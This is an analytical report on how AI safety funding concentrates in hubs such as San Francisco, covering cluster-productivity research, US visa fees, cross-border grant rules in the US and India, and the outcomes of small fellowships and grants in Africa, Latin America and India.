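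BlueDot Impact's Deep Field Fellowship will bring people to San Francisco for eight weeks from February 2027, with flights, housing and food paid, according to BlueDot's *Programs*. Incubator Week, also in San Francisco, gives would-be founders five days to try working together and offers up to $200,000 to those BlueDot decides to back. Paying for travel removes an obvious barrier for someone from Nairobi. But part of the benefit is meeting people in San Francisco, and those contacts are most useful to participants who stay.

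In September BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's programme of grants for people changing careers. It also offers to introduce the founders it supports to Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. A newcomer can therefore get training, a first grant and an introduction to a larger donor from one organisation.

The laboratories attract people because their staff know about methods and failures that their employers have not published, which makes them obvious mentors for work on advanced models. The laboratories are also large employers. McAleese counted 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, about one in seven of his total for technical research.

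Computing power is less tied to place, since anyone with enough money can rent processors over the internet. But free computing often depends on contacts or location. The OpenAI Foundation's new officer will help direct AI resources to grantees. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research on AI agents, but only in Britain.

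Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with its own budget, opened an office in San Francisco in 2024 to hire more staff and work closely with American researchers, according to its *Announcing our San Francisco office*.

People who move to a hub gain colleagues and references, and after a few years they have the experience funders want in a grantmaker. They can then recommend people they have worked with, many of whom will live nearby. It is unclear how often this happens, because funders do not routinely report how many of their reviewers are former grantees.

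### Funders that look further afield

Astralis supports AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China. It accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. But it takes no unsolicited requests, so a researcher in Jakarta has to wait for Astralis to notice them. The grantees that Manifund names are in Singapore and Europe.

The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund has no geographic focus and accepts proposals of one to three pages all year. Its donor has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. At least two of the four past grantees that Manifund names are German, but the foundation behind the fund supported them, possibly before the fund opened in September 2026. It is too early to tell whether the open application will change which countries grantees come from. The Foresight Institute has added a community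 site in Cape Town to its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

Astralis and the GTR fund together account for about 6 per cent of the money the thirteen funders expect to give this year, and some of that will still go to the usual places.

### The case for concentration

The best argument for paying people to work in hubs is that they do better work there. A researcher who is stuck can ask someone at the next desk, and one whose grant runs out can change employer without moving house. Safety researchers also have reason to be near the laboratories, because a new safety method helps only if the companies that build the most advanced models adopt it. Engineers at those companies are probably more likely to try a method that a friend has explained to them.

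Some of the strongest evidence on the size of this benefit comes from American inventors. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow prolific inventors as they moved between cities. He treated inventors in the same research field and city as a cluster, and compared each inventor's output in larger and smaller clusters. He controlled for differences between employers and for changes that affected a whole city.

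Moretti estimated that the elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size was 0.066. An inventor in a cluster twice as large produced about 5 per cent more patents a year, and one in a cluster ten times as large produced about 16 per cent more. Inventors' output rose after they moved and not before, so the result is probably not just due to successful people moving to big cities. He calculated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would reduce the country's patents by about 11 per cent.

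He also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline roughly halved the local cluster. Inventors there who worked outside Kodak and photography became about 21 per cent less productive compared with inventors in other cities. His main estimate predicts a loss of only about 4 per cent. Rochester's other economic troubles may explain some of the difference, or losing a cluster may reduce productivity more than joining one raises it.

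AI safety researchers probably also gain from working in larger clusters, but the size of the gain may differ. Moretti's data cover patents rather than safety research, and they end before video calls and shared online code became routine. His inventors were also already successful, and a beginner in Kampala with no mentor might gain far more than 16 per cent from moving to a hub. On the other hand, the estimate gives each researcher the same percentage gain whenever a cluster doubles. Growing from five people to ten in Nairobi would therefore help each of them as much as growing from 500 to 1,000 would in San Francisco, and it would need only five more people. A gain of 16 per cent also does not cover the cost of doubling someone's salary, and BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* states that the organisation sets salaries by comparison with San Francisco technology companies.

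Studies of remote teams test whether people do better work in the same place. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, examined about 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications. They called a paper disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. Teams spread over more than 600 kilometres were about a fifth less likely to produce such a paper than teams in one city. Members of distant teams shared technical tasks more than the work of thinking up and designing the research. The teams were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap may exist because distant teams take on different projects.

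In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation*, Brucks and Levav (2022) randomly assigned pairs of volunteers to think of new uses for a product either in the same room or by video call. Those in the same room produced about 15 per cent more ideas but were no better at picking the best one. In a second experiment, engineers at a company in several countries also produced fewer ideas over video.

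Both studies suggest that, in AI safety, distance does more harm when people are choosing a research question than when they are running an agreed set of tests. They are weaker evidence for gathering in San Francisco in particular, because they compare people who are together with people who are apart. They therefore support paying a team to work in the same room, which could be in Nairobi.

Short visits may provide some of the same benefit. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they could learn about each other's work. Attending the same session raised the chance that two researchers would apply for a grant together by 75 per cent, from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent. These researchers already worked near each other and could easily meet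 again. People who meet at a conference and then return to different continents may find it harder to follow up.

### Who is allowed to move

Foreign researchers who want to join an American hub also need permission to work there. The main visa for skilled employees is the H-1B, which the employer has to apply for. In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B workers, and a year later he extended it to 21 September 2027 (Caldwell, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*).

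The payment applies mainly to new workers outside the United States. It does not generally apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the country, according to Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues* (2026). Bringing an engineer over from Bengaluru could therefore cost $100,000 more than hiring an equally good Indian graduate of an American university. This favours people who could afford to study in America or won a scholarship to do so.

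The government may not be able to collect the money. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the guidance for the payment in June, and the government appealed. In September, Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* reported that the government could not collect the payment during the appeal. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) gives a different date and court for the order, and predicts that officials will argue that the order does not cover the new proclamation. An employer making an offer this autumn had to allow for a possible bill of $100,000, over three times the average award in grantmaking.ai's competition. A large laboratory can afford the bill much more easily than a charity with five staff.

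A second change also favours high-paying employers. The government has replaced the random lottery for the roughly 85,000 H-1B visas subject to an annual cap with one that gives better odds to jobs at higher wage levels. Universities and many nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, and therefore from the lottery, but not from the $100,000 payment. In August the government also proposed a fee of $103,265 for all capped petitions. The fee would apply to petitions for foreign graduates already in the United States, which the current payment does not cover.

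Researchers living on personal grants can rarely use the H-1B, because an employer must apply for it and they usually don't have one. Short training programmes depend on other visas, which have become harder for some researchers to get. From January 2026 the United States suspended most visitor, student and exchange visas for citizens of Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and several other African countries. A Nigerian researcher who is unable to enter the country cannot attend a fellowship in San Francisco, even if it pays for flights and housing.

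## How a grant crosses a border, and what stops it

A researcher who cannot get a visa can still receive money at home if the donor's terms and the law in both countries allow it. Suppose two equally good applicants, one in Nairobi and one in Bengaluru, each want $5,000 for computing time and a few months' living costs.

### A grant to Nairobi

BlueDot Impact is a likely donor for a grant of this size. The application takes about 15 minutes, and people who have taken BlueDot's courses have a better chance of getting a grant. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* lists 23 countries and territories where BlueDot cannot send money, and Kenya is not among them. The Nairobi researcher gets a decision in about five days and then submits a claim through an online portal.

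BlueDot pays after completing "any required checks". At most charities these would confirm the applicant's identity, confirm that the bank account is hers, and compare her name with government sanctions lists. She then receives a lump sum, less any transfer fees and exchange costs. If the banks took $40 and converted the rest at 2 per cent below the market rate, she would get about $4,860. She may also owe Kenyan income tax, depending on whether the tax authority treats the money as a scholarship or as earnings. She needs written approval for any major change of plan and must send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

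An American private foundation would have more to do, because the IRS, the tax authority, supervises its grants more closely than those of charities with broad public support. If a foundation breaks the rules, the grant is a "taxable expenditure", and both the foundation and any manager who knowingly approved it must pay a penalty tax.

A foundation that gives grants to individuals for study, travel or research needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure in advance. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the procedure must be objective, the pool of possible recipients must be reasonably large, and the people choosing must not stand to gain from the choice. If the IRS doesn't reply within 45 days, the foundation can treat the procedure as approved. The IRS may still object later, and any grants renewed after it objects become taxable.

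Approval covers the foundation's whole system, so it need not reapply for each new programme unless its procedures change materially, as the IRS explains. The foundation must keep a file on every recipient, with the information it used to judge them and their later reports, according to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*. A foundation that already supports individuals could therefore add a recipient in Nairobi with fairly little extra work. One that has only funded universities would have to design a procedure and get it approved to make one $5,000 grant.

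If the researcher belongs to a Kenyan organisation, the foundation could pay the organisation instead. This is simple if the American authorities already recognise it as a public charity, but few small research groups abroad will have arranged that. Otherwise the foundation has two options.

The first is an equivalency determination, in which a lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax adviser examines the Kenyan organisation and advises in writing that it is equivalent to an American public charity. The foundation can generally rely on that advice for two tax years.

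The second is expenditure responsibility, under which the foundation itself answers for how the money is spent. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out the steps:

1. The foundation looks into the organisation's history and managers before making the grant.
2. An officer of the organisation signs a commitment to keep records, report every year, repay anything not spent on the agreed purpose and stay out of elections and lobbying.
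3. The foundation collects the reports and describes the grant in its own annual tax return.

One foundation left a grant off its tax return by mistake, and the tax authority ruled the grant taxable even though the foundation corrected the return after the deadline. But an exemption for bodies that belong to a foreign government may cover some public universities.

Foundations often choose expenditure responsibility because an equivalency determination requires so much information at the start, according to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*. Expenditure responsibility requires a series of reports until the grantee has spent all the money, which can take several years. Farella Braun + Martel's *Final Regulations Provide Guidance for Private Foundations Making Foreign Grants* calls that process "costly and time-consuming". A foundation can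 still make a grant to Nairobi, but these requirements give it good reason to prefer larger grants.

### The same grant to Bengaluru

The Bengaluru application fails at the first step because India is on BlueDot's list of countries it cannot fund, along with China, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. China and India are the second- and fifth-largest producers of AI safety papers, so the list excludes two of the countries where a funder would most expect to find candidates. Sudan and the Congo publish far less, but a student in Kinshasa who does well in BlueDot's free course still cannot get BlueDot funding for a first project.

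BlueDot does not give reasons for individual countries. Sanctions probably explain North Korea and Iran, and war or unreliable banking may explain several others. India is not under such sanctions and has reliable banks, so the most likely reason there is its law controlling foreign donations.

That law is the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, or FCRA. Its official text, India Code's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (2010), allows anyone with "a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme" to accept a foreign donation only if they have registered with the central government or obtained its permission beforehand. According to the government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), registration lasts five years and is open to organisations that have operated for at least three. Prior permission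 covers one defined project, and the government ordinarily decides within 90 days, compared with five days for BlueDot.

By either route, the money must first arrive in an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. The recipient may not pass it on to anyone else, and needs special approval to spend more than 20 per cent of it on administration.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to one person working alone. The Act defines "person" to include an individual. It exempts scholarships, stipends and similar payments, but that exemption is written for people the Act otherwise bars from taking foreign donations, such as judges, politicians and public servants. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on FCRA* (2022), the Ministry of Home Affairs reasons that if even they may take a stipend, ordinary individuals obviously may too, without permission. But ICNL, which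 studies charity law, gives the example of an American who sends a friend in India $1,000 to help teach mathematics in a Mumbai slum, and says the friend needs to register.

Much therefore depends on how the donor describes the grant. Five thousand dollars to live on while studying machine learning looks like a stipend. The same sum to build and publish a safety test in Kannada, the main language of Karnataka, looks more like an educational programme. The ministry's answers are also an uncertain guide, because in 2020 Parliament replaced the rules they give on passing money to other organisations. Breaking the Act can lead to up to five years in prison. BlueDot therefore probably excludes India out of caution, and the exclusion does not prove that every such grant would be illegal.

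A donor could avoid the Act by paying for work instead of making a grant. The ministry does not count a foreign client's payment for goods or services as a foreign contribution. A charity could hire the Bengaluru researcher to run a set of tests and deliver the results, but it would have to decide in advance what it wanted done. A contract therefore suits a well-defined task better than exploratory research. A contract that is really a gift would be risky for both sides.

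The government denies that the Act is a ban. It counts about 16,200 registered organisations, which received 22,963 crore rupees in 2024–25, an average of about 14 million rupees each. It also lists scientific research among the permitted uses. Those figures show that established institutions can get foreign money. They are weak evidence about individuals or new groups, which cannot register until they have worked for three years on other funding.

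Small recipients also have more trouble staying registered. New rules from June 2026 require an organisation to have used at least a million rupees (on the order of $10,000) of foreign money in the previous two years. A group whose only foreign income was one $5,000 grant would fall short. Organisations must also now choose their activities from a list of 105 and name the states where they will work (Sriram, 2026, *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*). Those with foreign managers ordinarily cannot register unless the managers are of Indian origin.

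Under a bill now before Parliament, if an organisation's registration lapsed, a government-appointed authority would take over everything it had bought with foreign money, and could keep it if the organisation did not regain its registration in time. Sriram (2026) points out in *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* that this would include assets bought only partly with foreign money, and that an organisation could not leave the system without losing them. A laboratory that put $5,000 of foreign money towards a server might have to keep raising foreign money to keep the server. Registrations often lapse. In July, the government's website showed 14,449 active certificates, 22,498 cancelled and 15,212 expired. The committee examining the bill should report during the session of 21 to 30 December, according to Republic World's *Parliament's Winter Session From December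 21 To 30* (2026).

### Terms that exclude people in other ways

Many funders' eligibility rules exclude applicants before Indian law becomes relevant. Mercor's limit to applicants in the United States or Britain would exclude both researchers from a $5 million fund, enough for a thousand grants of this size. AI Forge's limit to American universities would exclude them from awards of about $1.5 million each, according to Manifund. Governments normally spend research money at home. Mercor doesn't have that reason, though two familiar legal systems are certainly easier to deal with than fifty.

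The British-led Alignment Project accepted applications from any country, but only from organisations with a legal registration number. It also pays grants monthly in arrears. If each payment arrives a month after the end of the month it covers, a university with the smallest standard grant, £50,000 over a year, will spend about £8,300 before it receives anything. With a £1 million grant over the same period, the figure is about £167,000. A rich university would hardly notice, but a small institute in Kampala might have to borrow. The UK AI Security Institute can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances and depending on need.

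Even specialist funders can have trouble making grants to individuals. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said it closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

### Why checking costs count against small grants

Checking a recipient takes about as long for a $5,000 grant as for a $500,000 one. If the checks cost a fixed amount F, they add a fraction F/G to the cost of a grant of size G. In the illustrative figures below, $500 covers ten hours of staff time at $50 an hour, and $2,500 covers legal work on an unfamiliar foreign organisation.

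| Size of grant | Added cost if checks take $500 | Added cost if checks take $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 250% |
| $5,000 | 10% | 50% |
| $50,000 | 1% | 5% |
| $500,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A percentage fee may not cover the cost of checking a small grant. Lightcone Commons, the shared grant round, charges 5 per cent on top of its grants, which would be $250 on $5,000 and $25,000 on $500,000. If checking each grant cost $500, the fund would lose $250 on the small one and make $24,500 on the large one.

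In practice, costs vary somewhat from grant to grant. American rules let a foundation ask fewer questions about a small grant or a grantee it already knows, and a second grant to the same person should need much less work.

A donor can also skip checks that cost more than they save. If 2 per cent of recipients would steal the money and a $500 check caught all of them, the check would save an average of $100 on a $5,000 grant and pay for itself only on grants above $25,000. For small grants, accepting an occasional loss is cheaper. This reasoning does not apply to sanctions checks, since a charity must obey sanctions law however small the grant.

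### Ways round the problem

A fiscal sponsor spares the donor most of the foreign paperwork, because an American foundation can pay an American public charity without exercising expenditure responsibility. But the sponsor still has to get the money to Nairobi, and it will charge a fee. A plausible fee of 8 per cent would take $400 from a $5,000 grant. Some funders limit such costs. The Foresight Institute's recent call, for example, capped overheads at 10 per cent. The foundation must also leave the choice of researcher to the sponsor. If it names the person it wants to support, the tax authority can treat the payment as a grant to that individual.

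A sponsor abroad does very little to help a grant reach India. Foreign money remains a foreign contribution however many intermediaries it passes through, and under the June rules a registered recipient must disclose the money's ultimate source, as The New Indian Express' *New FCRA Rules and the debate over foreign funding* (2026) reports. A sponsor inside India could receive the money but not pass it on, so it would probably have to run the project itself and employ the researcher.

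Local regrantors help with the checks. Someone in Nairobi with a budget of $100,000 can meet applicants, call their former professors and notice when a proposal describes a laboratory that doesn't exist. But AI safety is a small field in Kenya, so the regrantor will know many of the applicants and may have taught or worked with some of them. One person's dislike could also end a newcomer's chances. It would be safer to have two regrantors who can each approve grants independently, and to bar them from funding close colleagues. Even with local regrantors, the payments still cross a border if a charity in California makes them all.

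A block grant to a local institution reduces the cost of checking recipients, since the money crosses the border only once. For 20 grants of $5,000, checking each recipient from abroad at $500 would cost $10,000. If the funder instead checked one Kenyan university for $2,500, and the university checked the 20 researchers for $100 each, the total would be $4,500. These figures are illustrative, but the saving grows with the number of grants.

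The university may favour its own staff, take a share for overheads or spend months on approvals, and people without an affiliation could be worse off than before. If the donor is an American foundation using expenditure responsibility, the university must also promise to follow American rules on any grants it makes to individuals. A university in India could not use foreign money for grants to individuals, though a registered institute could have its own employees do the research.

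Computing credits avoid the bank transfer because the donor pays a cloud company, which gives the researcher in Bengaluru access to its computers. The Indian Act defines foreign contributions as articles, currency and securities, so rented computing may fall outside it, but a donor would want an Indian lawyer to confirm that. Credits suit someone who has a salary and needs to run a large experiment. They may expire or tie the project to one supplier, and they don't cover living expenses. A researcher who needs three months free from other work more than she needs computing would have to turn them down or do the research at night.

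For Kenya, the best arrangement is probably a block grant in which two or three local people choose the recipients and reserve some places for applicants from outside the host institution. For India, a donor's safest course is to support a registered institution that already employs researchers, and to offer credits to researchers who don't work at one.

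## What small grants and fellowships in poorer countries have produced

Several programmes have paid for AI safety work in Africa, Latin America and India. Costs per person range from about $35 for a weekend research event in Mexico to about $20,500 for three months in Cape Town. Nearly all the information about their results comes from the organisers, though outsiders can check some of it by reading the papers or looking at which other funders later gave money.

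### The fellowship in Cape Town

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026, is the best documented of these programmes. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. AI Safety South Africa, a local field-building group, ran the fellowship with the University of Cape Town and two foreign partners: the Cooperative AI Foundation, which paid part of the cost and oversaw the research, and Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS), which runs fellowships for people from other sciences.

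The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that over 1,000 people applied for the fellowship and the organisers took ten. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere.

In their proposal on Manifund, the organisers put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow and gave these shares:

| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
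|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsor | 8% | $1,640 |
| Meals and retreat | 7% | $1,435 |
| Office, memorabilia and other overheads | 7% | $1,435 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |

The stipend matches the $3,000 a month advertised in *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The fiscal sponsor's fee is four times the computing budget. That budget is $410 per fellow, but the fellows probably used much more computing than that because the cloud company Lambda also donated processor time. At the planned rate, ten fellows would have cost about $205,000.

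Money limited the number of places more than a lack of applicants did. When the organisers wrote their proposal, they had room for up to 15 fellows but could pay for only six. They had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later contributed. Its main lists for 2025 and 2026 include no South African recipient, so that money probably went through another organisation or was one of its faster grants.

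The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so at least six were from outside Africa and at least three were from high-income countries. A donor who paid for a place in Cape Town was therefore more likely to be supporting a visitor than a South African. Perhaps a third of the budget, for things like housing, meals and research managers, would have been spent in the city whoever the fellows were, but fellows could take their stipends home.

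A fellowship that brings people to South Africa can support researchers from Sudan, China and India, whom BlueDot Impact cannot pay in their home countries. The organisers said they wanted to help people who face visa restrictions elsewhere.

### What the fellows found

Two of the projects have become papers. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a website where AI agents take part in public debates for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and later writes opinions and ranks proposed group statements on the user's behalf. By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents.

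The agents did not represent individuals very well without further input from them. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The interview group had only 33 opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion, which is a problem for any system that relies on people to notice when an agent misrepresents them.

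The other paper, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AI agents cooperate more if they know they are alike. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told nine language models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, then went back to defecting at higher levels.

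A small example shows why similarity could matter to a selfish player. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Both plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting instead. If she thinks the other will make the same switch with probability *b*, she expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b* points, from defecting. When *b* is above one half, that is less than the 2 points she expects from mutual cooperation, so she should keep cooperating. Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general definition of equilibrium and proved that exact copies who follow it must choose the best outcome they can reach by all acting alike.

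In the experiments, Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. This is a weakness of the method, because an agent that trusts such a score could be led to cooperate with an opponent that intends to exploit it.

Both papers are real AI safety research that anyone can read, but how much of either is due to the fellowship is harder to say. Akash Kundu shares first authorship with Emanuel Tewolde of Carnegie Mellon, whose colleague Vincent Conitzer had already written about cooperation between similar agents. *Habermolt* has co-authors from MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Mentoring should lead to collaborations like these, but the mentors might have done similar projects with students at home. A programme that accepts one applicant in 100 will also pick people who have other options.

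The fellowship ended eight months ago, so there is little to report yet about fellows' careers. One encouraging sign is that PIBBSS, knowing from experience what running a programme in Cape Town involved, chose to hold its own first winter fellowship there, starting in November 2026.

### From volunteers to a government award

AI Safety South Africa had much less money when it started. Two of its leaders, Leo Hyams and Benjamin Sturgeon, earlier ran a pilot course in Cape Town with 18 volunteer facilitators, and 76 people finished it. After the course ended, Hyams asked donors for $220 per facilitator, $3,960 in total, in *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*, and raised nothing. The money could not have improved the course by then, but it might have made the volunteers more willing to help again.

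The group did have a small grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid Sturgeon four months' salary for research and for organising reading groups and hackathons, according to the grant database Longterm Wiki (2026).

According to the fellowship proposal on Manifund, by the autumn of 2025 AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and won $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for research on how to test AI systems well. Hyams had led a team of four that completed four tasks for the institute's bounty programme, which pays for finished work. He was also lead author of a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

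The British award is better evidence of ability than a good rating from course participants, because the institute had its own research to advance and could have given the money to someone else. But the award doesn't prove that the early grants were necessary. Hyams and Sturgeon had been willing to run a course with unpaid helpers, and people that determined may well have managed without the grants.

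The organisation also says it helped at least ten people decide to move into careers in AI safety. Its examples include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact and a fellow at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers. It ran two courses with over 100 participants each, so ten people would be under 5 per cent of participants if all of them came from those courses. That may not be a poor result for a cheap introductory course, but the organisers have not said how many of the ten would have moved anyway.

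### Nairobi and the University of Cape Town

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains researchers through a junior research fellowship. It has asked donors for a $12,000 stipend per fellow, plus conference travel, and was still $79,950 short of its target, a gap of between six and seven stipends (Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendation for ILINA includes $121,000 without conditions, which would pay for ten stipends but leave almost nothing for staff.

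ILINA says its former fellows have joined leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers in its appeal. One Manifund user who supported it said he knew the work of its founder, Cecil Abungu, and expected whatever Abungu did to turn out well. He may be right, but his endorsement is more about Abungu than the fellowship.

The work is mostly legal and political. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited projects on preventing biological attacks and on how existing law could help avert catastrophe. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and how poorer countries should adapt European AI law. Fellows can do this kind of research with a laptop and a good library, so most of them would have little use for a computing grant but do need a stipend to cover their time.

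The University of Cape Town has a much broader plan. In September 2025 it opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security with the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The hub has funding from the Canadian and British governments. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, along with workshops on testing AI systems and a curriculum for African policymakers.

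Under the heading "Impact & Outcomes", the UCT AI Initiative lists at least six publications, training for over 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. It names neither the publications nor the countries. The listed outcomes look like targets from a funding proposal, and donors should treat them that way until the university says which it has met.

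A university can give students degrees and keep employing people after a grant ends, which a three-month fellowship cannot do. A university also takes longer to produce results, and the hub is only 14 months old.

### Camps and weekends

Condor Camp began in Brazil as a residential programme that introduced students to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for the programme, $301,197 and then $652,465, both to support Brazilian students (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2024).

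In November 2024 Condor held a camp for 24 people in South Africa. The organisers' report on Manifund gives percentages, which work out as follows:

- Eight participants applied for entry-level positions, including a fellowship at Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two went further.
- Six helped to set up student AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch University.
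- Two worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through Hyams and Sturgeon's group.

Some people may appear in more than one of these figures. AI Safety South Africa lists work for the institute among its achievements, so both organisations may be taking credit for the same people.

The camp had 24 participants, but the percentages in its survey on obstacles to a career in AI safety imply 25 answers. The share worried about lacking knowledge fell from 60 to 32 per cent, but the share worried about funding rose from 20 to 40 per cent, perhaps because participants had learned how hard it is to get a grant. The final ratings were high, with 83 per cent willing to recommend the camp to friends, but those percentages imply only 18 answers. If none of the other six participants would have recommended it, the figure would be 63 per cent.

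In Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, the organisers recognised their work might make no difference, so they planned to choose students new to the field. This is sensible, since someone already applying for safety jobs has less to gain from an introduction. The report says costs were well below budget but does not give the amount. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that Condor has since wound down, as has the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City.

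Weekend hackathons, in which small teams try to complete a research project in two or three days, cost far less. Apart Research held one for the "Global South" on 19–21 June 2026, online and at sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia, according to its *HackTalk*.

Local organisers can run such sites cheaply. AI Safety México spent 38,728 pesos (about $2,300) on two hackathon sites, or about $35 per person, which implies about 65 people. Universities and government bodies lent the rooms, and the figure appears to leave out the organisers' own time. With the money for one place in the Cape Town fellowship, AI Safety México could run such a weekend for nearly 600 people if it found enough rooms and volunteers.

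A weekend is enough to find out who enjoys the work and is good at it, but it is rarely enough to finish anything that other researchers will use, so much depends on the follow-up. In *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the organiser of the Bogotá site says it needs somebody paid to keep people working between events, and asks funders for a full-time salary for that role. The organiser has an interest in saying so, but volunteers with other jobs will struggle to supervise a dozen unfinished projects.

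Apart's finances were fragile. Its funding was due to end in June 2025, and it appealed for help as an organisation that had turned people from over 26 countries into published researchers. It raised $135,000 in total. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that four regrantors gave $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. About three-quarters of the total therefore depended on Ngo's view that hands-on experiments were probably the best form of AI safety outreach.

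### Ten grants for ten papers

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered $15,000 each for papers on how AI had affected the United Nations' goals for poverty, health, energy and climate. It received over 100 proposals, mostly from the Global South, and chose ten after outside experts reviewed them. The institute's *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* lists the recipients. Seven were at institutions in Africa, India or Colombia, one was in Serbia, and another was a Kenyan researcher at Oxford.

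Each grant went to a nonprofit organisation, which could keep up to 15 per cent for overheads, and the researcher could spend the rest as they chose. The institute planned to choose the winners by late May and wanted papers of about ten pages by 13 September.

It has since posted eight papers, or one per $18,750. Three are by African researchers. Two of those, one by Nicholas Ngepah and colleagues and the other by Patrick Owoche and colleagues, are about maternal mortality. A Colombian team wrote about AI's unequal effects on the country's workers. The list has nothing from the Nigerian Academy of Science, which planned a study of AI in healthcare, or from the Addis Ababa Science and Technology University. But the institute calls the list a selection, so those two teams may have finished their work too.

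Eight papers from ten grants is a good completion rate for researchers in several countries who had less than four months to write. The institute has not published the reviewers' scores or said whether anyone used the findings. Few of the papers are about AI safety, even in the broad sense, because the call was mainly about whether AI was bringing the benefits that companies promised. The institute argued that if existing systems could already solve major problems, there would be less reason to risk building more powerful ones. The programme therefore shows that small grants can get papers written at universities in Kenya and Colombia, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can get good safety research done there.

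The competition also had a second track, on institutions to govern advanced AI. Across both tracks, it drew 130 entrants from 39 countries and awarded 16 grants totaling $240,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI* (2024).

### BlueDot's grants

BlueDot Impact makes far more small grants than any of these programmes. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gives running totals for four kinds of grant, which cover biological threats as well as AI:

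| Type | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1,359 | $4.3M | about $3,200 |
| Career transition | 84 | $5.3M | about $63,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organisations | 19 | $1.5M | about $79,000 |
| Media | 11 | $0.8M | about $73,000 |

Rapid Grants account for 92 per cent of the grants and 36 per cent of the money. The first 77 were much smaller, totalling just over $50,000, or roughly $650 each. When BlueDot Impact expanded the programme, it explained that most of these had paid for computing or access to AI models. It had concluded that some of its best grants were for other things, so it began to fund events and community work too, and raised the limit to $10,000. The limit is now $20,000.

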